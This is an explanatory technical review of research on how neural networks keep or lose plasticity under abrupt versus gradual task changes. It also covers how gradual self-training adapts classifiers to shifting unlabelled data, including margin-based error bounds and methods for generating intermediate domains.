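Blended labels also act as a regulariser, meaning that they discourage extreme solutions. With ordinary labels, a network that already classifies every image correctly can still lower its loss by making its output scores more extreme, which tends to enlarge the weights. At α = 0.1, the old label has a probability of 0.82 and each other class has 0.02, so the loss is lowest when their scores differ by ln 41, or about 3.7, and rises if the gap widens. In a 50-stage transition, 49 stages use labels softened in this way. An abrupt run with permanently softened labels would show how much the softening contributes, but Liu and Mou did not include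 one.

The run with an increment of 0.5 lost less plasticity than the abrupt run, even though both of its steps are large. Its only intermediate stage is the uniform one, where the labels carry no information about either task. A period of unlearning the old labels may therefore help substantially, even without a series of small moves from one solution to the next.

Softened labels cannot explain everything, however. Task sampling keeps the original targets, and it preserved plasticity in both text tasks.

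### Losing a basin or accumulating damage?

The timing of the decline counts against rate-induced tipping, in which an abrupt switch should move the parameters from a good basin to a poor one. A random relabelling changes about nine in ten labels, so a network that has memorised the old ones starts the new task near chance. If one such switch were enough to trap it in a poor minimum, the failure should often appear at the second task. But the perceptron's accuracy dropped only after about 20 abrupt switches, so any harm they did seems to have built up over many tasks.

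Liu and Mou measured several possible forms of damage. With finer increments, the largest curvature of the loss stayed lower and fewer units became dormant (active on at most 1% of test inputs). The network's internal representations also kept changing more from task to task, a sign that it was still learning. Plasticity and a healthier network went together in these measurements, but it's unclear which causes the other. The measurements also don't establish whether the parameters stayed in one basin. Measuring the loss along a line between successive solutions would have tested this more directly.

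A rival explanation is the optimiser, Adam, which Liu and Mou used to train every network. Adam divides a running average of recent slopes by the square root of a running average of their squares. At the default settings, the first average covers roughly the last ten updates and the second roughly the last thousand. When the labels change abruptly, the loss and its slopes jump, and the first average adjusts much faster than the second. If the slopes become a thousand times larger and keep the same sign, Adam's steps grow to about 6.6 times their steady size within a dozen updates.

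Lyle and colleagues trained a two-hidden-layer network to memorise random MNIST labels, which is almost the same task. When they repeatedly changed the labels, default Adam soon diverged. Most of the network's units became stuck, and it could no longer learn labels that a fresh network fitted perfectly. Making Adam's average of squared gradients react faster and increasing the constant in its denominator prevented the collapse. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) chose Adam partly as a stress test, because earlier work had implicated it in loss of plasticity. Abrupt switches may therefore do more harm in these benchmarks than they would under plain gradient descent.

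Speed would still matter in this explanation, because Adam's running average of squared gradients takes time to adjust, and a slow transition gives it that time. But the lag would be in the optimiser's average, so the remedy would be to change the optimiser's settings, whatever the shape of the basins.

Adam's instability also explains only part of the loss of plasticity. Lyle and colleagues found that plasticity often declines without stuck units, and could not attribute the decline to any single property they tested. Growing weights, which led Lyle and colleagues to re-warm the learning rate in their later work on grokking, also make a network less sensitive to each update. This kind of damage can accumulate as training continues, even if no single change of task is too fast.

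### Gradual change with the same number of updates

A later experiment removes two of these uncertainties. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, blend the losses themselves:

training loss = (1 − α) × old loss + α × new loss

The coefficient rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a chosen number of updates, and the old loss is computed on a single stored batch of old data. The experiments used a small perceptron trained on 100 successive versions of CIFAR-10, with either the pixels or the ten class names reshuffled each time. Averaged over ten seeds, the gradual runs reached higher training and test accuracy than the abrupt ones, and their lead in test accuracy was larger on later tasks. Neither Adam nor extra updates can explain the difference, because every run used plain stochastic gradient descent and 20,000 updates per task,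 including the transition.

Because the stored batch doubles the data in each update, Patil and colleagues also doubled the batch size in the abrupt runs, which helped only slightly. In a second control, they kept the abrupt switch but gradually raised the weight on the new loss from zero, like a learning-rate warm-up. This weight warm-up did about as well as the gradual transition when the pixels changed, but had little effect when the class names changed.

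The warm-up result is hard to explain as tipping. Once the landscape has jumped, gradient flow follows the same path from a given starting point at any learning rate, though more slowly at a lower one. A lower rate can therefore change the outcome only through the size or noise of the steps. On the shuffled-pixel task, much of the apparent benefit of gradual change may come from avoiding large early updates.

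The class-name result holds under both controls and is the better evidence that the path matters. Only the last layer has to change when the class names change, and the gradual transition kept the activations just before that layer much closer to those of the first task. It therefore better preserved the features that the network could reuse, though similar activations do not prove that the network stayed in the same basin.

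Intermediate transition lengths worked best. Among lengths between 100 and 20,000 updates, 500 was best for shuffled pixels and 5,000 for shuffled names. Spreading the transition over the whole task made performance much worse, because the old data influenced training for too long. With a fixed number of updates, a longer transition leaves less training on the new task, so the steady improvement that Liu and Mou found with finer increments won't necessarily continue indefinitely.

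A gradual blend also lets the network keep training on old data, which may help whether or not that data is withdrawn smoothly. Patil and colleagues separated the two effects using a vision transformer, a larger image classifier, which they had adapted from ImageNet to DomainNet, a collection of pictures in six styles. In one group of runs, they kept an equal mix of the old and new losses for half of training and then dropped the old loss at once. In the other, they faded the old loss out over the same period.

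| Transition | Accuracy on new task | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt switch, no old data | 75.9% | 14.0% |
| Equal mix for half of training, then abrupt removal | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| Gradual fade over half of training | 76.3% | 82.5% |

Access to the old data accounts for essentially all of the improvement on ImageNet. Fading that data out gradually added about a quarter of a percentage point on the new task, so having old data can matter far more than how quickly it is removed.

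### The sudden drop when a new task arrives

Abrupt switches can also cause a temporary failure called the stability gap, in which performance on earlier tasks drops sharply just after a new one begins, then partly or fully recovers. Tests at the end of each task miss it. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) notes that the gap appears even when the network keeps training on all the old data, so a lack of old examples is not the cause.

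Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the stability gap in systems that learn to balance a pole from rewards. Each new task rotated or reflected the sensor readings differently but left the physics and rewards unchanged. The systems kept practising all earlier tasks. Across 50 seeds, all four learning algorithms showed a steep drop in rewards on earlier tasks after at least one switch. Keeping the optimiser's state between tasks did not remove the drop.

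A drop in accuracy followed by recovery resembles reversible tipping. Patil and colleagues provide some evidence that the speed of the change matters here too. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, and accuracy on earlier tasks dropped much less when they phased in the new examples gradually.

Pusch and colleagues also checked whether moving between solutions required passing through bad performance. They tested networks along straight lines between the parameters at the end of successive tasks. For two of the algorithms, both versions of soft actor-critic, the reward on the first task stayed high along the line, even though it collapsed during training. The drop therefore came from the path the updates took, not from a barrier between two basins. For the other two algorithms, the reward also fell along the line, so a barrier is harder to rule out.

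The effect of the learning rate also suggests that the accuracy drop comes from the path training takes. In the bachelor's thesis *Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Sobocińska (2025) trained a perceptron on MNIST digits rotated by 0°, 80° and 160°, with full access to earlier rotations and 20 runs per setting. Higher learning rates made the drop deeper, although recovery was usually faster. If the drop came from falling behind a moving minimum, higher rates should have reduced it. At a rate of 0.001 there was no visible drop, but the network had still not learned the tasks well after 2,500 updates on each. At 0.2, the average drop was 7.8 percentage points and the final accuracy was 94.6%. Starting each task at a low rate and then raising it cut the initial drop to 4.4 points, but accuracy fluctuated later in each task.

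Changing the optimiser does not always prevent stability gaps. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) reports pronounced gaps with both Adam and gradient descent with momentum. The hardest case to explain by abrupt change is one cited in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, where the network's accuracy drops even though all the tasks come from the same distribution and the underlying problem stays the same.

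### When smaller or slower changes do worse

Making successive data sets more alike can reduce how well a network learns new tasks. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) varied how many old examples a network stored while it learned CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 in ten tasks each. Storing more examples makes the training data for consecutive tasks more similar, yet average accuracy on new tasks fell as the store grew. Storing old examples differs from making the same change more slowly, because the examples stay in the training data and also alter the final objective. The result still shows that a small shift between data sets does not guarantee plasticity.

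Gradual change can also make it harder to tell when a task has changed. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) describes the problem without clear task boundaries as less structured and potentially much harder. Many methods for preventing forgetting act at each boundary, for example by saving a copy of the network, and a smooth transition has no obvious point at which to do this.

Sometimes the best result even requires training to fall behind. Skriloff (2026), in *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks*, trained networks on two sets of yes-or-no answers to the same 128 inputs, switching between the sets every T updates. The aim was to do well on both throughout. If the sets disagree on a fraction r of the inputs, the best compromise is to give each answer a probability of one half on those inputs. This costs an average loss of r ln 2 on both sets. Skriloff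 scores each set as e raised to minus the loss, so a perfect score is 1 and the compromise scores 2^(−r) on both. The closest a network can stay to perfect scores on both sets is therefore

√2 × (1 − 2^(−r))

which is 0.41 when the sets disagree on half the inputs.

How close a network came to this limit depended on ηT, the learning rate times the switching period, which roughly measures how far training can travel before the next switch. If ηT was too small, the network fitted neither set well, and if it was too large, the network fitted the current set and forgot the other. The best ηT fell as the disagreement r grew, roughly as r^(−1.18) over 37 pairs of tasks, so doubling the disagreement cut the best ηT to a little under half. In the pairs that disagreed most, the best ηT was about 0.005 to 0.02, too small for the network to reach either minimum before the target changed again.

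## Why does self-training survive small shifts and fail on large ones?

Every new task in the plasticity experiments came with correct answers, but a deployed model often receives new data without labels. That data can also change over time. Sensors drift as they age, road conditions change around self-driving cars, and the signals a brain-machine interface reads can change within a day. Gradual domain adaptation is the problem of keeping a classifier accurate as its data shifts and no new labels arrive. The classifier first learns from labelled examples of one data distribution, the source domain. It then receives unlabelled examples from a series of intermediate domains, each slightly different from the last, and finally from the target domain, where its accuracy matters.

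Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analysed gradual self-training, a simple method for adapting a classifier to gradually shifting data. The current classifier predicts labels, called pseudolabels, for the next batch of examples. In their experiments, the method then discards the 10% of examples on which the classifier is least confident. It retrains the classifier on the rest as if the pseudolabels were true, with regularisation, and moves on to the next batch. The method uses no true labels after the source domain, so a classifier that falls behind the data trains on its own mistakes.

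### A shift that makes every label wrong

Kumar and colleagues show the danger with two examples in a plane, one from each class.

| Domain | Positive example | Negative example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Intermediate | (1, 1/3) | (−1, −1/3) |
| Target | (1, −1/3) | (−1, 1/3) |

The first coordinate identifies the class in all three domains. The second identifies it in the first two but predicts the wrong class in the target. Suppose the source classifier uses only the second coordinate, with weights (0, 1). It is perfect on the source and wrong on both target examples. Self-training directly on the target cannot repair this, because a new classifier with weights (−1, 0) fits the wrong pseudolabels perfectly and is still wrong on both examples. More unlabelled target data would not help either, because the unlabelled points would look the same if the classes were swapped.

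In the intermediate domain, the source classifier still labels both examples correctly, though with scores of only 1/3 and −1/3. Retraining aims for scores of at least 1 on the correct side, using a weight vector of length at most 1. The second coordinate alone can no longer reach that score, so the classifier must put a weight of at least 0.8 on the first coordinate and at most 0.6 on the second. Any such classifier gives the positive target example a score of at least 0.6, so its pseudolabels in the target are correct. Self-training therefore works when the shift is split into two steps, even though it fails when the same total shift happens in one.

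### What the margin guarantees

The theorem covers linear classifiers, which compute a score w·x + b for an input x and choose the class by its sign. The length of w is at most R, so an example must lie at least 1/R from the decision boundary to get a score of 1. This distance is the margin. Kumar and colleagues use the ramp loss, which is 1 for any score on the wrong side, 0 for a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and falls linearly in between. The average ramp loss is therefore never below the error rate.

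The shift between two domains is the larger of the Wasserstein-infinity distances calculated separately for each class. This distance is the smallest ρ for which one distribution can be turned into the other without moving any example further than ρ. In the two-class case, both steps have ρ = 2/3 and the margin is 1.

If ρ is below 1/R and the proportions of the classes stay the same, one round of self-training satisfies

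new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × old loss + α\* + (4BR + √(2 ln(2/δ)))/√n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here α\* is the lowest loss that any permitted classifier could achieve on the new domain. The last term shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples, n, grows, and B is a limit on the typical size of the inputs.

The proof starts from the fact that moving an example by ρ changes its score by at most ρR. After the shift, an example can get a wrong pseudolabel only if it was already misclassified or was classified correctly with a score below ρR. Each such example contributed at least 1 − ρR to the old loss, so their share of the data is at most the old loss divided by 1 − ρR. Replacing the true labels with pseudolabels raises the loss of the best classifier for the new domain by at most this share, and retraining finds a classifier that fits the pseudolabels at least as well. Measuring the retrained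 classifier's loss on the true labels instead can add the same share again, which explains the factor of 2.

One round of self-training can multiply the loss by at most 4 at ρR = 0.5, and by at most 20 at ρR = 0.9. Suppose the starting loss is 0.1%, unlabelled data are unlimited and a perfect classifier exists in every domain. With a factor of 4, the bound on the loss rises to 0.4%, 1.6%, 6.4% and 25.6%, then passes 100% in the fifth round. With a factor of 20, it passes 100% in the third. Under the same conditions, a classifier that starts with zero loss still has zero loss after any number of rounds.

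The factor approaches 2 as the shift approaches zero, so the bound still doubles at every round when almost nothing changes. But Kumar and colleagues prove that if the distribution does not change at all, the loss after T rounds is at most T + 1 times the starting loss, so a loss of 1% can reach at most 11% after ten rounds. Self-training can add errors only through examples near the boundary, and without a shift no new examples appear there. Later work, including *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), improved the bounds for changing data.

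### How small errors can double

When the distribution changes, error can grow exponentially. Kumar and colleagues construct an example on a line, with a margin of 1 and the decision boundary at 0. Half the data are negative examples at −10. The positive examples sit at about 1, except for a small share α of the data at −0.1, on the wrong side of the boundary. In the first shift, positives making up α/2 of the data move from 1 to 0.5. In the second, they move to −0.1. If the boundary has stayed at 0, the error is now 1.5α. The next pair of shifts moves a group twice as large across the boundary, and so on.

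The error starts at 1% and rises to 2.5% after four shifts, 8.5% after eight and 32.5% after twelve. After fourteen it is 50%, and the classifier gets every positive example wrong. No shift exceeds 0.6, and a boundary at −5 would separate the classes in every domain by far more than the margin.

However, with these positions the boundary stays at 0 only if retraining settles in the nearest minimum. After the first shift, a boundary at 0 has a loss of 1.15α on the pseudolabels, with 0.9α from the points at −0.1 and 0.25α from those at 0.5. A boundary at −0.5 has a loss of only α, because the ramp loss is capped at 1 per example. A search for the lowest loss would therefore move the boundary to −0.5 or beyond, and the next round would label the points at −0.1 correctly. Placing the misclassified points at −0.49 and letting each group pause at 0.505 fixes the example. With a starting error of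 1%, no other boundary then has a lower loss until the error is already large. The largest shift is 0.995, which is still below the margin.

The same paper describes an idealised setting in which errors do not build up. The two classes are round Gaussian clouds of equal spread, centred at μ and −μ, so the best classifier weights point along μ. Kumar and colleagues assume that μ is never shorter than some length B, that it moves by at most B/4 between domains, and that unlabelled data are unlimited. They analyse a label-free update that minimises an average penalty on examples close to the boundary. It searches only among weights of length at most 1 that lie within 1/2 of the previous weights.

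This unlabelled loss has several minima. Reversing the sign of the weights leaves it unchanged, so every good minimum has an equally low counterpart that assigns each cloud to the wrong class. The starting point alone determines which one the update reaches. A shift of at most B/4 moves the best weights by at most 1/4, so a classifier that starts within 1/4 of the best weights for the source is within 1/2 of the best weights for the next domain. Kumar and colleagues prove that the best weights for the next domain are the only minimum in the region searched, so the update finds them exactly. The initial error disappears after one step, and the same argument covers every later step.

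In this setting the classifier tracks a moving minimum and avoids a competing one. Each cloud also moves as a whole, whereas in the example on the line small groups of positives break away and collect on the wrong side. The result depends on the update finding the lowest point in the region it searches, which Kumar and colleagues do not prove for ordinary self-training.

### Why regularisation and hard labels matter

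Self-training needs regularisation even with unlimited data, whereas in ordinary supervised learning regularisation matters most when data are scarce. This is because the classifier's predictions already match the pseudolabels it has just assigned. Without a limit on the weights, the classifier can reduce the loss to zero by multiplying them all by a large number, which makes every score exceed 1 in magnitude but leaves the decision boundary where it was.

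Without a limit on the length of the weight vector, the classifier in the two-class case could triple its weights from (0, 1) to (0, 3). The intermediate examples would then score 1 and −1, and the loss would be zero. But the classifier would still ignore the first coordinate and get both target examples wrong. With the limit, it can reach the required scores only by turning the boundary away from the examples, which restores the margin for the next shift.

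Hard labels also push the classifier to change. A soft pseudolabel records the classifier's confidence, such as a 0.7 probability that an example is positive. The usual log loss on that label is lowest when the new classifier also outputs 0.7, so the current parameters are already optimal and training need not change them. A hard label rounds 0.7 up to 1, so training can lower the loss by moving the boundary further from the example.

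The guarantee also depends on the choice of loss. The more common hinge loss keeps growing as an example moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary, so a few distant mislabelled examples can stop the boundary from moving. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which two shifts of 2/3 of the margin raise the error to 100% under the hinge loss, however small the starting loss. They note that the hinge loss still tends to work better in practice because it is easier to minimise.

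### The first experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested gradual self-training on three data sets. Portraits contains photographs of American high-school seniors, and the task is to classify them by gender. The source is the first 2,000 photographs, from 1905 to 1935. The next 14,000 are the unlabelled intermediate data, and the target is 2,000 photographs from 1969 to 1973. In rotating MNIST, the digits' rotation increases gradually from at most 5 degrees in the source to between 55 and 60 in the target. Each image appears at only one angle, so the method cannot follow an individual digit as it turns. The third data set consists of synthetic Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. The table gives average accuracy on the target over five runs.

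| Method | Gaussian clouds | Rotating MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on target data only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

On Portraits, the source classifier was 98% accurate on new photographs from the years it was trained on and 75% accurate on the target years. Direct adaptation raised accuracy on the target years to 77%, and gradual self-training raised it to 84%. On rotating MNIST, pooling the same unlabelled images without their order worked much worse than the gradual method, so the order accounts for most of the gain there. The gradual method's advantage is smaller on Portraits and depends more on the amount of training. When every method trained for 50% more passes, direct adaptation reached 80.7%, while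 gradual self-training stayed at about 84%.

Regularisation made a large difference. These networks used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and batch normalisation. In Kumar and colleagues' summary, removing both lowered accuracy from 84% to 77% on Portraits and from 88% to 46% on rotating MNIST. In the closest comparison, where both versions start from the same unregularised source model, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 76.5% on Portraits and from 83.8% to 45.8% on rotating MNIST. Soft labels with regularisation gave 80.1% and 44.1%, respectively.

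Another experiment tested whether more data could replace regularisation, using the same digits rotated by 3 degrees per step for 20 steps. With 2,000 images, accuracy was 93.1% with regularisation and 55.7% without it. With 20,000 images, accuracy was 87.4% with regularisation and 55.1% without it. Ten times as much data did not help the unregularised networks, as the theory predicts.

The theorem does not strictly cover these experiments. It assumes linear classifiers with the ramp loss, but the image classifiers were convolutional networks trained with cross-entropy loss. The theorem also requires fixed class proportions, and the proportion of women in Portraits changes over the years. Gradual self-training also did poorly over a longer stretch of Portraits. When Kumar and colleagues extended the intermediate data to 20,000 photographs and tested on the next 2,000, its accuracy was only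 60.6%, compared with 56.5% for direct adaptation.

Newer methods have higher reported accuracy than gradual self-training. In *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), Huang, Cao and colleagues train a network to move the features of one domain smoothly towards those of the next, and use the labelled source examples to keep the classes apart. They report 97.0% accuracy on rotated MNIST and 87.6% on Portraits, compared with 83.8% and 82.6% for gradual self-training. The self-training figures match those in Kumar and colleagues' regularisation test to one decimal place, so they may come from that earlier paper. If they do, differences in the set-up could account for part of the improvement.

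### Why mixing in target images does not help

A change can also be gradual if target images slowly replace source images, without the images themselves gradually rotating. Kumar and colleagues built 20 such stages from rotating MNIST. The first contained 5% target images, the second 10%, and so on, with source images making up the rest. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy on the target, about the same as the 33.0% from direct adaptation.

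These steps are small by one common measure, total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is at most 0.05 between successive stages. But the Wasserstein-infinity distance is large, because some images, however few, have to turn by about 55 degrees. Target images are just as hard for the source classifier to label when they make up 5% of the batch as when they make up all of it. No stage contains digits at 20 or 30 degrees, which the classifier could label more reliably and then use to learn about digits at larger angles.

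Liu and Mou mixed old and new examples in much the same way in their task sampling, and this preserved plasticity in both of their text tasks. But their new examples had true labels, so even a small share of them moved the network towards the correct answers for the new task, and mixing in old examples made that change gradual. With pseudolabels, most of the labels in that small share are wrong. The training loss may change just as gradually, and a network could follow its minimum closely, but the classifier at that minimum would be a bad one.

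In *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) mix only neighbouring domains, without true labels. They raise the weight on the newer domain from 0 to 1 while the model relabels the data batch by batch. Digits in neighbouring domains differ by only a small rotation, so the model can still label most of them correctly. They report gains of 0.94 to 11.2 percentage points over the next-best method on four data sets. Their explanation is that a single round of labelling leaves some wrong labels, which compound from one domain to the next.

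### How far the margin resembles a basin edge

Self-training can fail in a way that resembles rate-induced tipping. A good classifier exists in every domain, but self-training can succeed when a shift comes in small steps and fail when the same total shift comes in one large step. The margin acts like the distance between a minimum and the edge of its basin. Each shift reduces the margin and retraining restores it, much as a lagging parameter returns to the minimum when the landscape stops moving. This is only an analogy, because Kumar and colleagues do not derive their theorem from a basin of the training loss.

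Time also works differently in the two theories. The self-training theorem limits the shift per retraining, not per update. It assumes that each retraining finds the best fit, however many updates that takes. The nearest equivalent in tipping theory is a system that moves in steps, with conditions held fixed during each step.

Systems that move in steps can tip more easily than continuous ones. *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* (2015) shows that a single continuous variable does not tip if every earlier position of the stable state lies inside its current basin. *Rate-induced Tipping in Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* shows that a variable that moves in steps can tip even when this condition holds. In its counterexample, the stable state jumps from 0 to 3 for one step and then returns. While the stable state is at 3, its basin runs from −1 to 8, so a variable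 at 0 is inside it. That step carries the variable to 6, but the basin ends at 5 once the stable state is back at 0, so the variable runs off to infinity.

Self-training has a similar weakness. A classifier can label one batch perfectly and still, after retraining, have a boundary that some examples will cross at the next shift, as the classifier with weights (0, 3) does. The theorem therefore has to track the ramp loss, which includes the margin, rather than the error rate alone.

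Self-training also differs from the two-valley curve, where the slope of the true loss pulls a lagging parameter back, because the lagging classifier supplies its own training labels. If it mislabels a group of examples, retraining can fit those wrong labels, and the training loss may stay low while accuracy falls.

The theorem's bound of 1/R is not a critical rate for self-training. The theorem gives no guarantee for larger shifts, but they need not cause failure. For instance, if all the examples slide along the boundary without getting closer to it, the classifier still labels them correctly however far they go. Steady drift below a critical rate is safe, but shifts smaller than 1/R are not always safe. In the example on the line, every shift is below the margin, but the errors keep growing until the classifier mislabels an entire class.

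## How many intermediate steps should adaptation take?

Each extra step of self-training can add errors, even though Kumar and colleagues' margin condition seems to favour splitting a large shift into as many small ones as possible. The classifier relabels the data at every step, so it can repeat its old mistakes and make new ones. Under Kumar and colleagues' theorem, the loss can double in a single round even if the data barely move.

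Suppose the total shift is three times the margin, unlabelled data are unlimited and a perfect classifier exists in every domain. If T equal steps cover the shift, each one is 3/T of the margin, and the loss can grow by a factor of at most (2/(1 − 3/T))^T. The theorem gives no bound for three steps or fewer. The factor is 4,096 for four steps, 3,125 for five, 4,096 for six and about 36,000 for ten. The bound is tightest at five steps, but even then it allows a starting loss of 0.01% to grow to 31%.

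### A bound that grows linearly

For longer chains, Kumar and colleagues' bound has the form

target loss ≤ e^(CT) × (source loss + C√(log T/n))

where n is the number of unlabelled examples per domain and C stands for constants. Wang, Li and Zhao replaced this exponential growth with linear growth in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*. Without its logarithms and confidence terms, their bound is

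target loss ≤ source loss + C₁TΔ + C₂T/√n + C₃/√(nT)

Here Δ is the average Wasserstein distance between neighbouring domains, so TΔ is the length of the whole path. The simplest version of this distance is how far examples must move on average to turn one distribution into the other, whereas Kumar and colleagues used the largest move. If the classifier is fixed and neither its scores nor the loss function can change abruptly, its loss changes between domains at most in proportion to the Wasserstein distance.

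The third term comes from retraining. The new classifier reproduces the old one's pseudolabels on the n examples it sees, but it may disagree with the old one elsewhere. This can happen at every step, and it matters less when n is large. The last term depends on the total number of examples, nT, and falls as T rises because each step adds n more.

The linear bound is consistent with the earlier example on a line, where errors grow exponentially although no data point moves far. The group of data points that moves doubles in size with each pair of shifts, so the average distance moved doubles too, and the path length grows as fast as the error.

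However, the bound does not show that self-training helps, because the same argument applies to a source classifier that never adapts. That classifier's target loss is at most the source loss plus C₁ times the direct distance from source to target, which is never longer than a path through intermediate domains. The newer bound by Huang and colleagues has the same limitation, because it holds for any fixed classifier. It adds up the distances between neighbouring domains in a feature space and has no term for labelling errors at each step.

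### Finding the best number of steps

If the path has a fixed length, adding steps does not change TΔ. Only the last two terms depend on T, and their sum is smallest at

best T = (C₃/(2C₂))^(2/3)

For instance, the best T is about 10 when the source loss is 0.02, the path term is 0.10, n = 10,000, C₂ = 0.25 and C₃ = 16.

| Steps T | Path | Retraining | Total data | Bound on target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
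| 1 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.160 | 0.283 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.080 | 0.210 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.051 | 0.196 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.215 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.023 | 0.268 |

Quadrupling the data per step would halve both variable terms, which lowers the bound but leaves the best T at 10. If the total amount of data is fixed instead, extra steps only divide it into smaller batches. The last term is then constant, the retraining term grows as T^(3/2), and the fewest steps give the lowest bound. In this theory, extra steps help because they add data, not because they make each shift smaller.

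Wang, Li and Zhao give a formula that limits the average step to Δmax instead of fixing the path length. With all constants set to 1, the best T is the larger of

L/Δmax and (1/(2(1 + Δmax√n)))^(2/3)

where L is the direct distance from source to target. The second number is always below 0.63, so the first one decides. With L = 1 and Δmax = 0.1, the answer is ten steps for any sample size, which is simply the smallest number that the limit allows.

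The way the bound produces a best number of steps is also a problem. Wang, Li and Zhao first derived a simpler bound without the last term, under which fewer steps are always better. They looked for another bound because experiments had favoured a moderate number of steps. But their final bound contains the terms of the simpler one plus additional positive terms, so it is no tighter. The last term makes the bound fall and then rise as steps are added, but this doesn't prove that extra steps reduce the true loss.

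The formula also cannot be used to choose T for a real network, because C₃ contains log(nT) raised to a power that increases with depth. For a three-layer network with 2,000 images per step, ten steps and all other constants equal to 1, the last term alone is about 22. The bound therefore places no limit on the error rate, which cannot exceed 1 anyway.

The experimental evidence is better. Wang, Li and Zhao tested gradual self-training on rotating digits, digits with shifting pixel values, the Portraits photographs, and Cover Type, a table of forest measurements ordered by distance to water. They tried three sample sizes per domain on each data set and repeated every setting 20 times. Target error first fell and then rose as T increased. But each extra domain also added n examples and another round of training, so the initial improvement may not come from smaller shifts.

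### Generating intermediate data

Real intermediate data are often unavailable or too scarce. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) generates them with a method called GOAT, which aims to place the intermediate domains in order along the shortest path from source to target, where TΔ is smallest.

The method first passes the source and target images through the early layers of the source network, which turn each image into a list of numbers called features. It then solves an optimal-transport problem, matching source features to target features with the least total movement. One source point may have to split its weight among several target points.

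Each generated domain contains one point from every match, all at the same fraction of the way from source to target. If a source point at (0, 0) matches a target point at (4, 2), three generated domains would contain (1, 0.5), (2, 1) and (3, 1.5). Ordinary gradual self-training on these points then trains the network's remaining layers. The matching uses no target labels, so it can pair images of different classes. He and colleagues justify the path by assuming that the same features imply the same label probabilities in every domain.

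Blending an upright digit with a rotated one pixel by pixel gives two overlapping digits, not one turned halfway, so it matters that the method blends features instead. In tests on rotated digits, features from the second convolutional layer gave the best accuracy. Raw pixels did much worse, and deeper layers also did worse. Optimal matching clearly beat random matching and came close to the true correspondence between images.

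He and colleagues tested GOAT with zero to four real intermediate domains, and with up to four generated domains between each pair of neighbouring real ones. The table gives average target accuracy over five runs. The column with no generated domains shows results for ordinary gradual self-training.

| Data set | Real intermediate domains | 0 generated per gap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
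| Digits rotated by 45° | 0 | 50.3% | 48.5% | 47.2% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Digits rotated by 45° | 4 | 75.5% | 83.8% | 84.0% | 86.4% | 82.7% |
| Digits with shifted pixel values | 0 | 40.5% | 54.4% | 63.2% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| Digits with shifted pixel values | 4 | 77.4% | 84.4% | 91.8% | 91.0% | 91.3% |
| Portraits | 0 | 73.3% | 74.0% | 73.5% | 73.6% | 74.2% |
| Portraits | 4 | 82.0% | 82.8% | 83.6% | 82.4% | 81.8% |
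| Cover Type | 0 | 63.0% | 64.2% | 65.0% | 66.2% | 66.5% |
| Cover Type | 4 | 67.7% | 69.6% | 68.1% | 69.7% | 69.4% |

GOAT builds the extra domains from existing data, so these results come closer to isolating the effect of step size than the earlier experiments did, although more domains still mean more rounds of training. With four real domains, accuracy on rotated digits peaked at three generated domains per gap (20 steps in all) and fell at 25. On Portraits and Cover Type, most differences between one and four generated domains were smaller than the 95% confidence intervals of one to two points. The results support adding some steps more clearly than any particular number of steps.

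The quality of the path matters more than the number of steps. Shifting every pixel value by the same amount moves the data in a straight line, and four generated domains nearly doubled accuracy on that task with no real intermediate data. Rotation moves the data along a curve, and generated domains between 0 and 45 degrees slightly reduced accuracy. They helped once at least two real domains marked out the curve.

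Normalising flows, reversible networks that transform one distribution into another, can also generate intermediate data. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) describes them as an alternative when real intermediate domains are sparse. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, a flow-based method reached 84.6% on Portraits but only 62.6% on rotated digits.

### Adaptation without repeated labelling

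Huang and colleagues' method seems to weaken the case for a best number of steps. It uses the labelled source examples to move features between domains, so it does not have to train on its own predictions at every step. They varied the number of real intermediate domains from zero to six.

| Intermediate domains | Rotated digits | Digits with shifted pixel values | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
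| 0 | 92.6% | 94.7% | 80.9% | 71.6% |
| 1 | 95.1% | 97.9% | 83.2% | 69.2% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 74.7% |
| 4 | 96.8% | 99.2% | 86.4% | 75.5% |
| 6 | 97.0% | 99.2% | 87.6% | 76.1% |

The gains shrink, but accuracy does not peak and then fall. This is consistent with pseudolabels causing the decline in gradual self-training, though accuracy could still fall beyond six domains. The method also reaches 92.6% on rotated digits in a single step, higher than the 83.8% that Huang and colleagues list for gradual self-training with intermediate domains. If the 92.6% result holds up, failure after a large jump is a weakness of self-training, not of adaptation in general.

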